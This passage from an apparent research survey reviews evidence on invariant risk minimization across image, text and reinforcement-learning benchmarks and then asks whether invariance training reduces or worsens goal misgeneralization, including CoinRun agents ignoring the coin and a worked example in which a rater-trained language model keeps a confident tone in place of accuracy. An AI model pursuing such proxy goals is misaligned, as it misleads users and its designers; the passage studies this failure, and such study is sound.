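IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST has rarely carried over to data not built to test IRM. In two large comparisons from 2020, networks trained with IRM mostly did no better than ERM networks in new environments, and sometimes did much worse. In later experiments on text, IRM produced large gains, but only when the researchers had built the environments around a particular varying cue.

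### Seven image datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz created DomainBed, a testbed for running many methods under the same conditions. In its first release, they compared nine methods on seven image datasets. Two were versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. Each of the other five combined pictures from several sources, such as different camera traps, or in several styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. They held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

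The table shows average test accuracy under three rules for choosing among the 20 settings.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

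IRM came out ahead only when the researchers used test data to choose the settings, and its lead came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged about 71% and IRM 69% under the same rule. Under the first rule, most of IRM's deficit came from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. Without DomainNet, the two methods were nearly tied, and they were again in later DomainBed results. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists those results as 70.9% for ERM and 70.6% for IRM on the six datasets other than DomainNet.

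ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They note that these techniques might also improve competing methods.

DomainBed is a better guide to whether IRM helps on typical image collections than to whether it can remove a cue whose relation to the label varies. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. This is close to covariate shift, where Ahuja, Wang and colleagues found no clear advantage for either IRM or empirical risk minimization.

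### Choosing settings without the test environment

The Colored MNIST scores depend heavily on the selection rule. Each score is an average over three tests, one for each held-out environment. When the reversed environment is in the training data, colour is right only about half the time across the pooled data, so even ERM has to use shape, which gives at most 75% accuracy. When the reversed environment is held out, a network that uses colour gets 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, so under the first rule both methods probably did well on the two easy tests and failed the hard one. Yet IRM's 70.2% under the third rule means some of the 20 random settings worked. The first rule did not pick them, because it selects for accuracy on data in which colour is still reliable.

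Holding out a whole training environment for validation is closer to the real task. It assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from the same population of environments. But each Colored MNIST test has only two training environments, so holding one out leaves just one to train on, and every representation counts as invariant in a single environment. A search done this way can't identify which penalty weight will work with two environments.

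Choosing settings on the test environment avoids both problems but uses information that a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless whoever proposes it also specifies how to choose its settings. For IRM, choosing the penalty weight amounts to deciding how far future environments may depart from the training data, and the training data alone do not contain that information.

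### Hospitals, camera traps and reviewers

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with changes that occur in practice. They chose settings on environments separate from those used for training and testing. Several of the datasets have far more environments than DomainBed's, including over 200 camera traps and 5,008 product reviewers. If IRM's main problem were a shortage of environments, it should have done better on these datasets.

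IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets tested. The table shows six of these results. Higher scores are better, but the rows use different measures.

| Task | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Identify animals at new camera traps | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Detect tumours at a new hospital | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Identify cell treatments in new laboratory batches | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Predict ratings by new reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 |
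| Complete code in new repositories | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| Detect toxic comments, worst demographic group | 56.0 | 66.3 |

The difference on the hospital task is within the variation between runs, but IRM did worse on the animal and cell-treatment tasks by more than that variation. IRM's one success, on toxic comments, came from an implementation that trained the network on more examples from rare groups. Group DRO reached 70.0 on the same task.

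Noise in the penalty may explain some of the large losses, though Koh and colleagues did not test this. The cell dataset has 1,139 treatments and only one image of each per laboratory batch, so each environment has little data for estimating the gradient used in the penalty. A search that included very small penalty weights should have limited these losses, because IRMv1 with a weight of zero is the same as ERM.

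### Biases in sentence pairs

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) studied natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Standard datasets for this task contain known biases. For example, the second sentence in a contradiction often includes a negation, so a model can do well by looking for words like "not" without comparing the two sentences.

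The researchers began with a toy task on single letters, in which an extra letter predicted the label during training but was always wrong in the test. ERM scored 0% in the test and IRM 100%. They then fine-tuned BERT on real sentences with an added marker, which matched the label in 70% of the examples in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always wrong, ERM reached 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, while a model trained without markers reached 88.9%. IRM therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM lost because of the marker.

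ERM lost much less than in the toy task because the sentences were a better cue than the marker. A model that used them well was right about 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the marker. In the toy task, as in Colored MNIST, the researchers had flipped some labels so that the varying cue was more accurate.

For biases already in the data, Dranker and colleagues had to construct the environments. They trained a model on the second sentence alone and sorted examples by whether this biased model was right, wrong or undecided. They then built one environment where it was right on 70% of the biased examples and another where it was right on 90%. IRM reached 65.1% accuracy and ERM 62.6% on test examples that the biased model got wrong, but IRM scored 91.4% and ERM 97.4% on those it got right. A similar experiment on word overlap between the sentences produced a gain of 1.5 points, less than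 the variation between IRM runs.

IRM did no better than ERM on one independently built test set and did worse on another, perhaps because the test sets' biases differed from those that the training environments exposed. It also needed a strong, common bias and plenty of data. With smaller training sets, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy. Those runs also do badly in training, so a researcher could at least discard them without test data.

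### Three sources of shortcuts

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested whether IRM's success depends on how a varying cue, or shortcut, arises. (They cite Dranker and colleagues for weak results with text genres as environments, but the main experiments in that study all use constructed environments.) Their three tasks were to identify helpful book reviews, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They created shortcuts in three ways:

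- Label-generated: they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the". It matched the label in 70% of the examples in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Confounding: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- Selection bias: they inserted nothing but selected examples so that an existing property went with the label in 70% or 90% of cases. For plot descriptions, they favoured long romances and short thrillers.

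A frozen copy of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, turned each text into 768 numbers. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top, with either ERM or IRMv1. They then reversed the shortcut and measured accuracy.

| Shortcut | Book reviews: ERM / IRM | News: ERM / IRM | Film plots: ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
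| Confounding | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

When the shortcuts no longer held, IRM did better than ERM in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. When they still held, it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse. IRM helped regardless of where the shortcut came from, and it even worked on film plots, which the researchers treat as effects of the genre. However, they kept the proportions of thrillers and romances constant, and they warn that a change in these proportions could undermine the method.

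Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by comparing accuracies on reversed data, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would call an oracle method. This probably matters little for label-generated shortcuts and selection bias, because IRM beat ERM at almost every weight they tried. The confounding results are less secure. Grunenwald and colleagues describe IRM as consistently better, but ERM had the higher accuracy in every confounding comparison in their search for a penalty weight. The search averaged over several shortcut strengths, which may partly explain the conflict.

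### Small differences and noisy labels

The researchers also varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between the two environments. With no difference, IRM behaved like ERM. A slight difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and larger differences generally helped more. Slight differences were enough partly because there was so much data. With 40,000 examples per environment and a shortcut that is right about 85% of the time, a difference of one percentage point is about four times the typical sampling error, whereas with 1,000 examples it would be smaller than the sampling error.

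Label noise had a larger effect on ERM than on IRM. In the penalty search on book reviews with label-generated shortcuts, ERM's accuracy after reversal fell from 41.2% with clean labels to 6.1% when 25% of the training labels were wrong. IRM's stayed at about 67%. On news articles with clean labels, ERM was more accurate, at 80.7% against 73.3% for IRM with the penalty weight the researchers later adopted. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM reached 80.5%.

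This helps reconcile the study with the small gains that Dranker and colleagues found. Noise weakens the invariant cue, so ERM relies more on the shortcut and there is more for IRM to correct. When the text itself predicts the label well, ERM may already be fairly robust, and the penalty can do more harm than good.

### Biographies and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession, using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with both. They paired professions whose biographies were mostly of men with professions whose biographies were mostly of women. They resampled the data so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of one environment and 80% of the other, and flipped 25% of the training labels. In the test data, every biography was of someone from the profession's minority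 gender.

Across ten pairs, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where the text offers fewer clues besides gender. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, still worse than guessing. In a separate task with six professions, which the researchers ran only once, ERM reached 70.6% after the reversal. ERM evidently relied less on gender when the professions differed more.

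In film reviews, the researchers replaced some actors' names with Morgan Freeman's, mostly when the review was positive, and with Adam Sandler's, mostly when it was negative. A pretrained model may already associate these names with good or bad films. The name matched the label 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. The table gives accuracy on three versions of the test reviews.

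| Method | Original review | Name agrees with the label | Name contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but less accurate on the original reviews. A penalty weight of 10 gave slightly higher overall accuracy than ERM (74.5% against 73.9%) but removed only about a fifth of the sensitivity.

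The averages also hide a difference between the classes. With a weight of 100, inserting Morgan Freeman into negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while inserting Adam Sandler into positive reviews raised it by 5.1. The classifier had started to associate Sandler's name with positive reviews instead of ignoring it, and the resulting gain partly offset the loss in the average.

### Reversed shortcuts and a linear layer

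A method that discards shortcuts does best in tests where the shortcut reverses, so whether it is worth using depends on how often reversals happen. On book reviews with inserted words, IRM was 5.6 points less accurate than ERM while the shortcut held and 55.5 points more accurate after it reversed. If the two sets of accuracies are comparable, IRM has the better average once more than about 9% of future examples come from the reversed environment. The same calculation gives thresholds between 4% and 36% for the other eight tests. Someone who expects the shortcut to last would do better with ERM, unless the rare failures are especially harmful.

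The linear layer also makes the problem easier because it has too few parameters to memorize tens of thousands of labels. It therefore avoids the failure in which a large network fits every example and the penalty vanishes. Each test also has essentially one varying cue. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, one varying cue requires about two environments, the number the researchers had. Theorem 9 of *Invariant Risk Minimization* would require 1,536 environments for a single output and 768 inputs. Two real hospitals or websites would differ in many ways at once, so success in these tests doesn't mean that two environments would be enough in practice.

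### Features that ERM already learns

In these text experiments, ERM and IRM used the same 768 features. ERM therefore had access to the information that IRM used to classify 67% of the reversed book reviews correctly, but ERM's linear layer gave too much weight to the inserted words. This fits a different explanation of why networks fail in new environments. Ordinary training may already produce the right features, and only the last layer may misuse them.

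If so, it should be enough to retrain the last layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Refit the last layer on a smaller dataset in which the varying cue does not predict the label, for example with cows and camels equally common on grass and on sand.

The two-bit environments show why this can work. Suppose the frozen features include both the invariant cue $X_1$ and the varying cue $X_2$, and that $X_2$ is wrong half the time in the balanced dataset. $X_2$ is then uncorrelated with both the label and $X_1$, so least squares gives it a weight of zero. The fitted predictor is $0.5X_1$ when $X_1$ is wrong 25% of the time and $0.8X_1$ when it is wrong 10% of the time. These are the exact IRM solutions, and the second is for the case where IRMv1 fails.

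The need for a balanced dataset is a drawback, because someone has to know the varying cue and find examples in which it does not predict the label. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) describes Deep Feature Reweighting, a method of this kind, as requiring group labels. IRM requires only a record of which source each example came from, so it could in principle find a cue that nobody had thought of.

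Retraining the last layer also can't recover a feature that the network never learned. DistilBERT learned its features from a large body of general text, so its success is weak evidence about networks trained from scratch on biased data. If colour explains most of the labels, such a network may learn little about shape. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou therefore proposed building a rich set of features before applying a method such as IRM. Their procedure trains in several rounds, emphasizing examples that the existing features handle badly, and then combines the resulting features in one network.

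IRMv1 did much better on Colored MNIST after a period of ERM training, which suggests that its penalty is better at selecting features than at creating them. If the network has already learned the features, IRM could be applied only to the last layer, where retraining on balanced data would be a simple alternative. If the features are missing, a stronger penalty will probably not produce them.

### Reweighting and more varied data

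Medina and colleagues compared several methods on image data using a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst group, the combination of label and varying cue for which accuracy was lowest.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 25.1% | 64.6% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |

Much of the large gain on Waterbirds may come from how training examples were sampled rather than from the IRM penalty. ERM trained on randomly drawn examples, whereas IRM drew equally from each environment. Four methods that match feature distributions also sampled equally and scored between 84.7% and 85.6%. The researchers also used Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and test. On its easier version, worst-group accuracy was 86.2% for IRM and 84.1% for ERM, but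 on the harder version it was only 35.2% for IRM and 54.9% for ERM.

Some positive evidence comes from naturally occurring environments. Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, predicted harmful vibrations in drilling equipment and treated each well as an environment. Compared with ordinary training, IRM improved performance on new wells by 8%, and a method that matches features across wells improved it by 10%. Fine-tuning on a few labelled examples from the new well helped further.

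None of these experiments settles how IRM would affect a large language model. Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, which is small by current standards, and Grunenwald and colleagues leave the full fine-tuning of language models to future work. They report that in an earlier study, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) trained language models with an invariance objective and found clearer benefits in controlled tests of bias removal than on broad collections of text. The classification experiments showed the same pattern.

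IRM therefore has little support as a general replacement for ERM. It looks most useful when a strong, unlabelled shortcut varies between known data sources. When group labels are available, reweighting is usually simpler and has often done at least as well.

More varied data can help more than either. For some WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training data with labelled examples from the test environments and retrained with ERM. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 39.8% for classifying cell treatments and from 32.3% to 48.6% for satellite images from the region where the model did worst. IRM had lowered both scores. Data augmentation adds variety without collecting new examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way to remove features, since a network trained on randomly recoloured images learns to ignore colour. But augmentation requires knowing which changes should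 not affect the label, and collecting new examples requires access to the new environment before the model is used there.

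## How invariance training could reduce goal misgeneralization

A classifier that relies on a varying cue gives wrong labels in a new environment. A system that takes actions may instead work competently towards the wrong outcome. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent still acts capably in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward.

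*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extends the definition to any learning system and adds that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions. The definition concerns behaviour, so the system doesn't have to represent a goal explicitly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a bot that knew the order often showed the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although its observations included the penalties it was receiving.

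Goal misgeneralization is different from a loss of competence. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and earned roughly no reward. Goal misgeneralization is also different from a wrong training signal, because the agent had only ever earned reward for visiting the correct spheres. An agent with a faulty reward function can score highly while doing something its designers did not want, whereas the agent that followed the wrong bot scored badly on the reward it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that goal misgeneralization and a faulty reward function can occur in the same system.

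The distinction affects the choice of remedy. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent that plans with a more accurate model of the world will probably make fewer incompetent mistakes, but if its goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more effectively.

Langosco and colleagues test whether behaviour is goal-directed by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is following a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. For a simulated agent that walked to where the goal used to be in a simple grid, the goal-directed explanation had a probability of 99.99%. For an agent that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 6.7%. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, which is hard to write down for a complex system.

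### CoinRun

The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

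The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues likewise found that more varied training prevented goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

Even agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. They may not have done so because they had learned to pursue the coin, even weakly. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, reports a 3.63% advantage for a standard agent and suggests that the agent may have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

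A little variation is not always enough. In another game, a mouse must find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese somewhere in an upper-right region of the maze and varied the size of that region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the cheese's exact position.

### The argument in four premises

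Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might help a model learn the true cause of its reward, but they did not test this. Their suggestion depends on four premises:

1. What an agent pursues depends on the cues that predicted reward in training.
2. The relation between the proxy and the reward varies across the training environments. A proxy is a cue or goal that went together with the intended one in training and can part from it later.
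3. The relation between the intended cue and the reward is the same in all of them.
4. The invariance penalty removes the proxy and keeps the intended cue.

In CoinRun, touching the coin is the intended cue and reaching the end of the level is the proxy. Each IRM environment is a group of CoinRun levels.

The first premise is only roughly true of CoinRun. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, so an invariance penalty on the critic could correct the critic's predictions without fully correcting the agent's behaviour.

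Whether the second premise holds depends on how the coins are placed. The table shows how often each event brings a reward in two groups of levels, assuming a moved coin is never at the end.

| Levels with a moved coin, by group | Touching the coin | Reaching the end | Can IRM tell the cues apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | No |
| 2% and 2% | 100% and 100% | 98% and 98% | Only by their training loss |
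| 2% and 20% | 100% and 100% | 98% and 80% | Yes, because the end is not invariant |

If the coin never moves, both cues are invariant and equally accurate, so IRM gives no reason to prefer the coin. If it moves equally often in both groups, the end still looks invariant, but the coin is the better predictor. Invariance rules out the end only when the coin moves more often in one group than in the other. Similarly, IRM could detect the problem with the misleading bot only if some training bots were less reliable than others.

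The third premise is true of CoinRun by design, since the coin is worth 10 points in every level. It is less likely to hold when people supply the reward. If two groups of raters have different standards for a helpful answer, the relation between helpfulness and reward varies between the groups, and an invariance penalty could remove the cue that the designers want to keep.

The fourth premise is the weakest for this game. Once some coins have moved, the coin predicts reward perfectly and the end of the level does not, so ordinary training already favors the coin and leaves little for a penalty to correct. A penalty also cannot rule out a predictor that combines the coin with the wall but makes no mistakes in training. The information bottleneck is meant to fix this weakness.

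IRM would help more if the intended cue were harder to read. Suppose an agent misjudged whether it had reached the coin 25% of the time, and the coin was away from the end in 10% of levels in one group and 20% in the other. These error rates match the favourable two-bit case, where ERM follows the varying cue whenever the cues disagree and IRM ignores the varying cue. The maze may be a better test than CoinRun, because agents trained in the ordinary way on the maze kept using location even when it was an imperfect guide. Grouping mazes by the size of the region where the cheese can appear would provide the variation that IRM needs.

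### From labels to actions

An agent's actions determine what data it sees next, whereas a classifier's training data stay the same while it learns. An agent that always runs right collects almost no information about what would happen if it turned back for a coin. The relation between a cue and later reward can also change as the agent improves. For example, seeing a coin across a pit predicts little reward until the agent learns to jump. A penalty measured on old data may therefore be uninformative about the current agent.

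There are also no correct labels to predict. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, replace the label with the choice of action. A policy $\pi$ chooses actions from a representation $\Phi$ of the observations, and it has to be the best policy on that representation in every training environment $d$:

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi} \sum_d R^d(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar{\pi}} R^d(\bar{\pi} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } d$$

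Here $R^d$ is the average total reward instead of a loss. The environments may differ in any way that leaves the best actions unchanged. The algorithm adapts the game version of IRM by replacing each environment's classifier with a policy.

Sonar and colleagues tested the method, IPO, on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent controls a system with 20 state variables, which it observes together with 1,000 distracting measurements. These measurements depend on the state differently in each environment. In the second, an agent has to use a key to open a door and reach a goal. In the third, a robot arm opens doors with stiff hinges. The table gives results in new environments for the simpler version of IPO, which leaves the representation fixed.

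| Task | Training environments | Ordinary training | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control with distractors (cost, lower is better) | 2 | 97.7 | 78.8 |
| Control with distractors (cost, lower is better) | 10 | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| Grey keys after training on red and green (reward) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Doors with the highest friction tested (success rate) | 2 | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The control task is the clearest evidence, because the agent has to ignore measurements whose relation to the state varies. A policy that ignored them perfectly would have a cost of 32.1. But some of the gain is available without invariance training. Adding a second layer to the ordinary policy reduced its cost to 86.2 with two environments and 51.4 with ten. With only 100 distractors and five environments, the two-layer policy's cost was 36.3, better than both versions of IPO.

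The other differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and they provide little evidence about goals. Red and green keys worked equally well in training, so colour was never a proxy for reward, and an agent that struggles with grey keys has probably lost some competence. In the door experiment, however, the agents' strategies differed. In three of five runs, the ordinary agent learned to push with the outside of its hook, which works less reliably on stiff doors, while the IPO agent learned to hook the handle in all five.

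*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies environments that have the same hidden states, dynamics and reward, and differ only in their observations. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning.) For example, new wallpaper in a kitchen changes a dishwashing robot's observations but not what it can do there.

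For such problems, the direct causes of the reward are not enough. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the immediate reward, but an agent also needs the velocities of the cart and pole to predict future reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the reward's direct and indirect causes together give a representation that works in every environment. For linear problems, they find these variables by running invariant causal prediction on the reward, then on each of its causes, and so on until no new causes appear. In CoinRun, this method would have trouble identifying the coin's position as a cause if the coin were always in the same place relative to the end of the level.

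For images, Zhang and colleagues train a network to predict rewards and future states from features shared across environments. They train a second network to identify the environment from those features, and train the first to prevent this. After training with two background colours, their method predicted the motion of a simulated running robot against new colours better than IRM did. They found IRM "very brittle to tune in practice". In a version of CartPole with misleading extra variables, performance in a new environment also dropped less with their method than with pooled training or IRM applied to the critic.

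Training features so that they don't reveal the environment is a form of distribution matching, which can discard a true cause if its distribution changes between environments. This is less of a problem when only the appearance changes. It could become a problem if the coin were often on the left in one group of levels and on the right in another, because its position would then help to identify the group.

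### Copying an expert

Imitation learning avoids the problem of missing labels by training a policy to predict an expert's actions. This makes it more like classification, but a policy that predicts well may still act badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the light can learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the driver's behaviour well, but when it drives the car itself, it never starts braking because the light is off until someone brakes.

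De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and later work usually calls it causal confusion. Unusually, extra information makes the policy worse. When they added the previous action to the observations in the video game Pong, the policy predicted the expert's moves better but earned less reward. They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), in which a network given the car's past path predicted the driver's actions better than one without it. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

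The failure has the same statistical source as the one in CoinRun, but a car that does not brake has lost competence and does not appear to be pursuing another goal. IRM might help if the data came from different kinds of road, because the light shows that the driver was braking a moment ago, and this may predict further braking better in city traffic than on a motorway.

De Haan and colleagues use interventions instead:

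1. Convert each observation into a list of separate variables.
2. Train one network that can imitate the expert using any subset of those variables.
3. Let the network act with different subsets and record the total reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree.
4. Keep the subset that does best.

With 30 variables there are about a billion subsets, so the researchers assume that each variable contributes separately to the score, which lets them test only a small sample of subsets. On two simple control tasks, this method identified the true causes after tens of trial runs. On Pong and another Atari game, UpNDown, it did as well as a policy that never saw the misleading variable. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games.

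De Haan and colleagues' method needs variables that are already separate, a requirement that also limits invariant causal prediction. When they mixed the variables in one task, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also criticizes the method's simplified tests and its need for trial runs. The paper's own method targets only the tendency to copy the previous action, but it can learn entirely from recordings.

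Later methods obtain the missing information in other ways. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting conditions of each demonstration to find and mask misleading variables, without querying the expert again. On two simulated tasks, it performed nearly as well as a policy from which the researchers had removed those variables by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they perform a task and trains the network to attend to the same places. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stands beside it. If the bowl is beside the cup in every environment, comparing environments cannot help, but a person's gaze might show that only the cup matters.

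### Whether scale solves the problem

There is an argument that special training will still be needed with much larger models and datasets, at least for models trained to predict a fixed dataset. The argument starts from variables that the data do not record.

Suppose a model predicts whether buses will be late from whether people are carrying umbrellas, but its data do not mention rain. When people are carrying umbrellas, buses are late 80% of the time if it is raining and 20% of the time if it is dry. In a wet city where 90% of umbrellas are carried because of rain, buses are therefore late 74% of the time when umbrellas are out. In a sunny city where 90% of umbrellas are carried for shade on dry days, the figure is 26%. If the data contain equal numbers of umbrellas from both cities, ERM predicts 50%, which is wrong in each city. More data from the same cities would make that estimate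 more precise but would not correct it for either city.

The error becomes more serious when the model has to make decisions. Taking away the umbrellas would not make the buses run on time, but a model trained only on observations has never seen the result of such an action. Its own actions may also create situations absent from the data. City labels would help, because the model could learn a different relation for each city or use IRM to detect that the umbrella is unreliable.

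One reply is that large datasets usually contain clues to the missing variable. A text about late buses may mention wet streets or name the city, and a large network could infer the rain from these clues. Text also contains much human knowledge about causes, so a model can learn without an experiment that umbrellas do not delay buses. Another reply is that the true causal structure describes many situations more compactly than a long list of correlations, so larger models should be more likely to learn it. The counterargument is that several hidden variables may explain the same data equally well, and that a model may know about causes without using that knowledge reliably.

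Another reply is that developers can continue training a model after its initial training. If the model only learns to predict new recordings, it may learn the unreliable correlations of the new setting. Training through action is more informative because the model sees the effects of its own interventions. Yet CoinRun agents learned through action from the start and still ran past the coin. They could not move the coin, so their actions seldom separated it from the end of the level.

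A system's knowledge of causes doesn't determine what it will pursue, either. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the system to be capable of the intended task. A model could therefore correctly identify the coin and still run to the wall.

### Reward models and other remedies

IRM applies more directly to reward models, because they learn from a fixed set of human judgements, much as a classifier does. Reward models also suffer from causal confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward models learned the wrong causes of people's preferences, even from many comparisons. This happened with every method of collecting preferences that the researchers tried.

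Training an invariant reward model would require data from several environments, such as different groups of raters or different kinds of questions. If longer answers won 80% of comparisons in one group and 60% in another, while accurate answers won equally often in both, IRM could train the reward model to ignore length and still use accuracy. The debiasing method of Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues has a similar aim but relies on assumptions about how the text was produced. Either method would mainly correct the training signal. Even with a perfect reward, an agent could learn a proxy, as the CoinRun agents did.

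CoinRun allows a limited comparison of remedies for the agent itself. Moving some of the coins works, but someone has to think of moving them. *CoinRun* reports that the ACE agent ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") generalized to the intended goal after training with every coin at the end and then continuing to learn, without reward information, in levels with moved coins. ACE needs access to the new levels but not to their rewards, whereas IRM needs rewards from training groups that already differ. IPO and the method of Zhang and colleagues were tested on other tasks, so their scores are not comparable with these results.

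Shah and colleagues also suggest training several models that all fit the training data and asking a person what to do when the models disagree. In CoinRun, one model might head for a moved coin and another for the end of the level, which would reveal the ambiguity before the agent acted. Shah and colleagues warn that a system that requires the models to agree unanimously could be too cautious to be useful. The models also have to learn different goals. If moving right is the easiest rule to learn, they may all learn it and run past the coin without disagreeing.

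## How invariance training could make goal misgeneralization worse

An invariance penalty favours cues that have a stable relation to the training signal, so it will favour a proxy whose relation to that signal is more stable than the intended cue's. No one seems to have published this as a full argument against IRM, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann come close in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They expect AI systems to learn goals that are "more consistently correlated with reward", other things being equal, and warn that unwanted goals can fit this description too. One can infer that IRM could strengthen the tendency they describe, because it selects for consistency on purpose.

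### A stable proxy and a varying goal

In a constructed example similar to the two-bit environments, two groups of raters approve or reject a language model's answers. The designers want accurate answers, so accuracy is the intended cue and a confident tone is the proxy. Accuracy doesn't match the verdict for 5% of answers in the first group and 15% in the second, which checks facts less carefully. Tone doesn't match the verdict for 20% of answers in both groups. Half of the verdicts are approvals, and the two cues' errors are independent given the verdict.

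In the pooled data, accuracy mispredicts the verdict 10% of the time and tone 20%, so ERM follows accuracy whenever the two conflict. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as −1, the average verdict on an accurate answer is 0.9 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, so accuracy is not invariant. The average verdict on a confident answer is 0.6 in both. The only invariant predictors are one based on tone alone and one that always predicts zero. Tone has the lower loss, so exact IRM keeps only tone, which is the proxy. IRMv1 with a large penalty weight does the same, because its extra solutions, which rely on the varying cue, don't exist when the stable cue is wrong 20% of the time.

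Now suppose conditions change, so that accuracy disagrees with the verdict 10% of the time and tone disagrees 80% of the time, perhaps because people have started asking the model questions that it often gets confidently wrong.

| Method | Cue it follows | Correct in first group | Correct in second group | Correct in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
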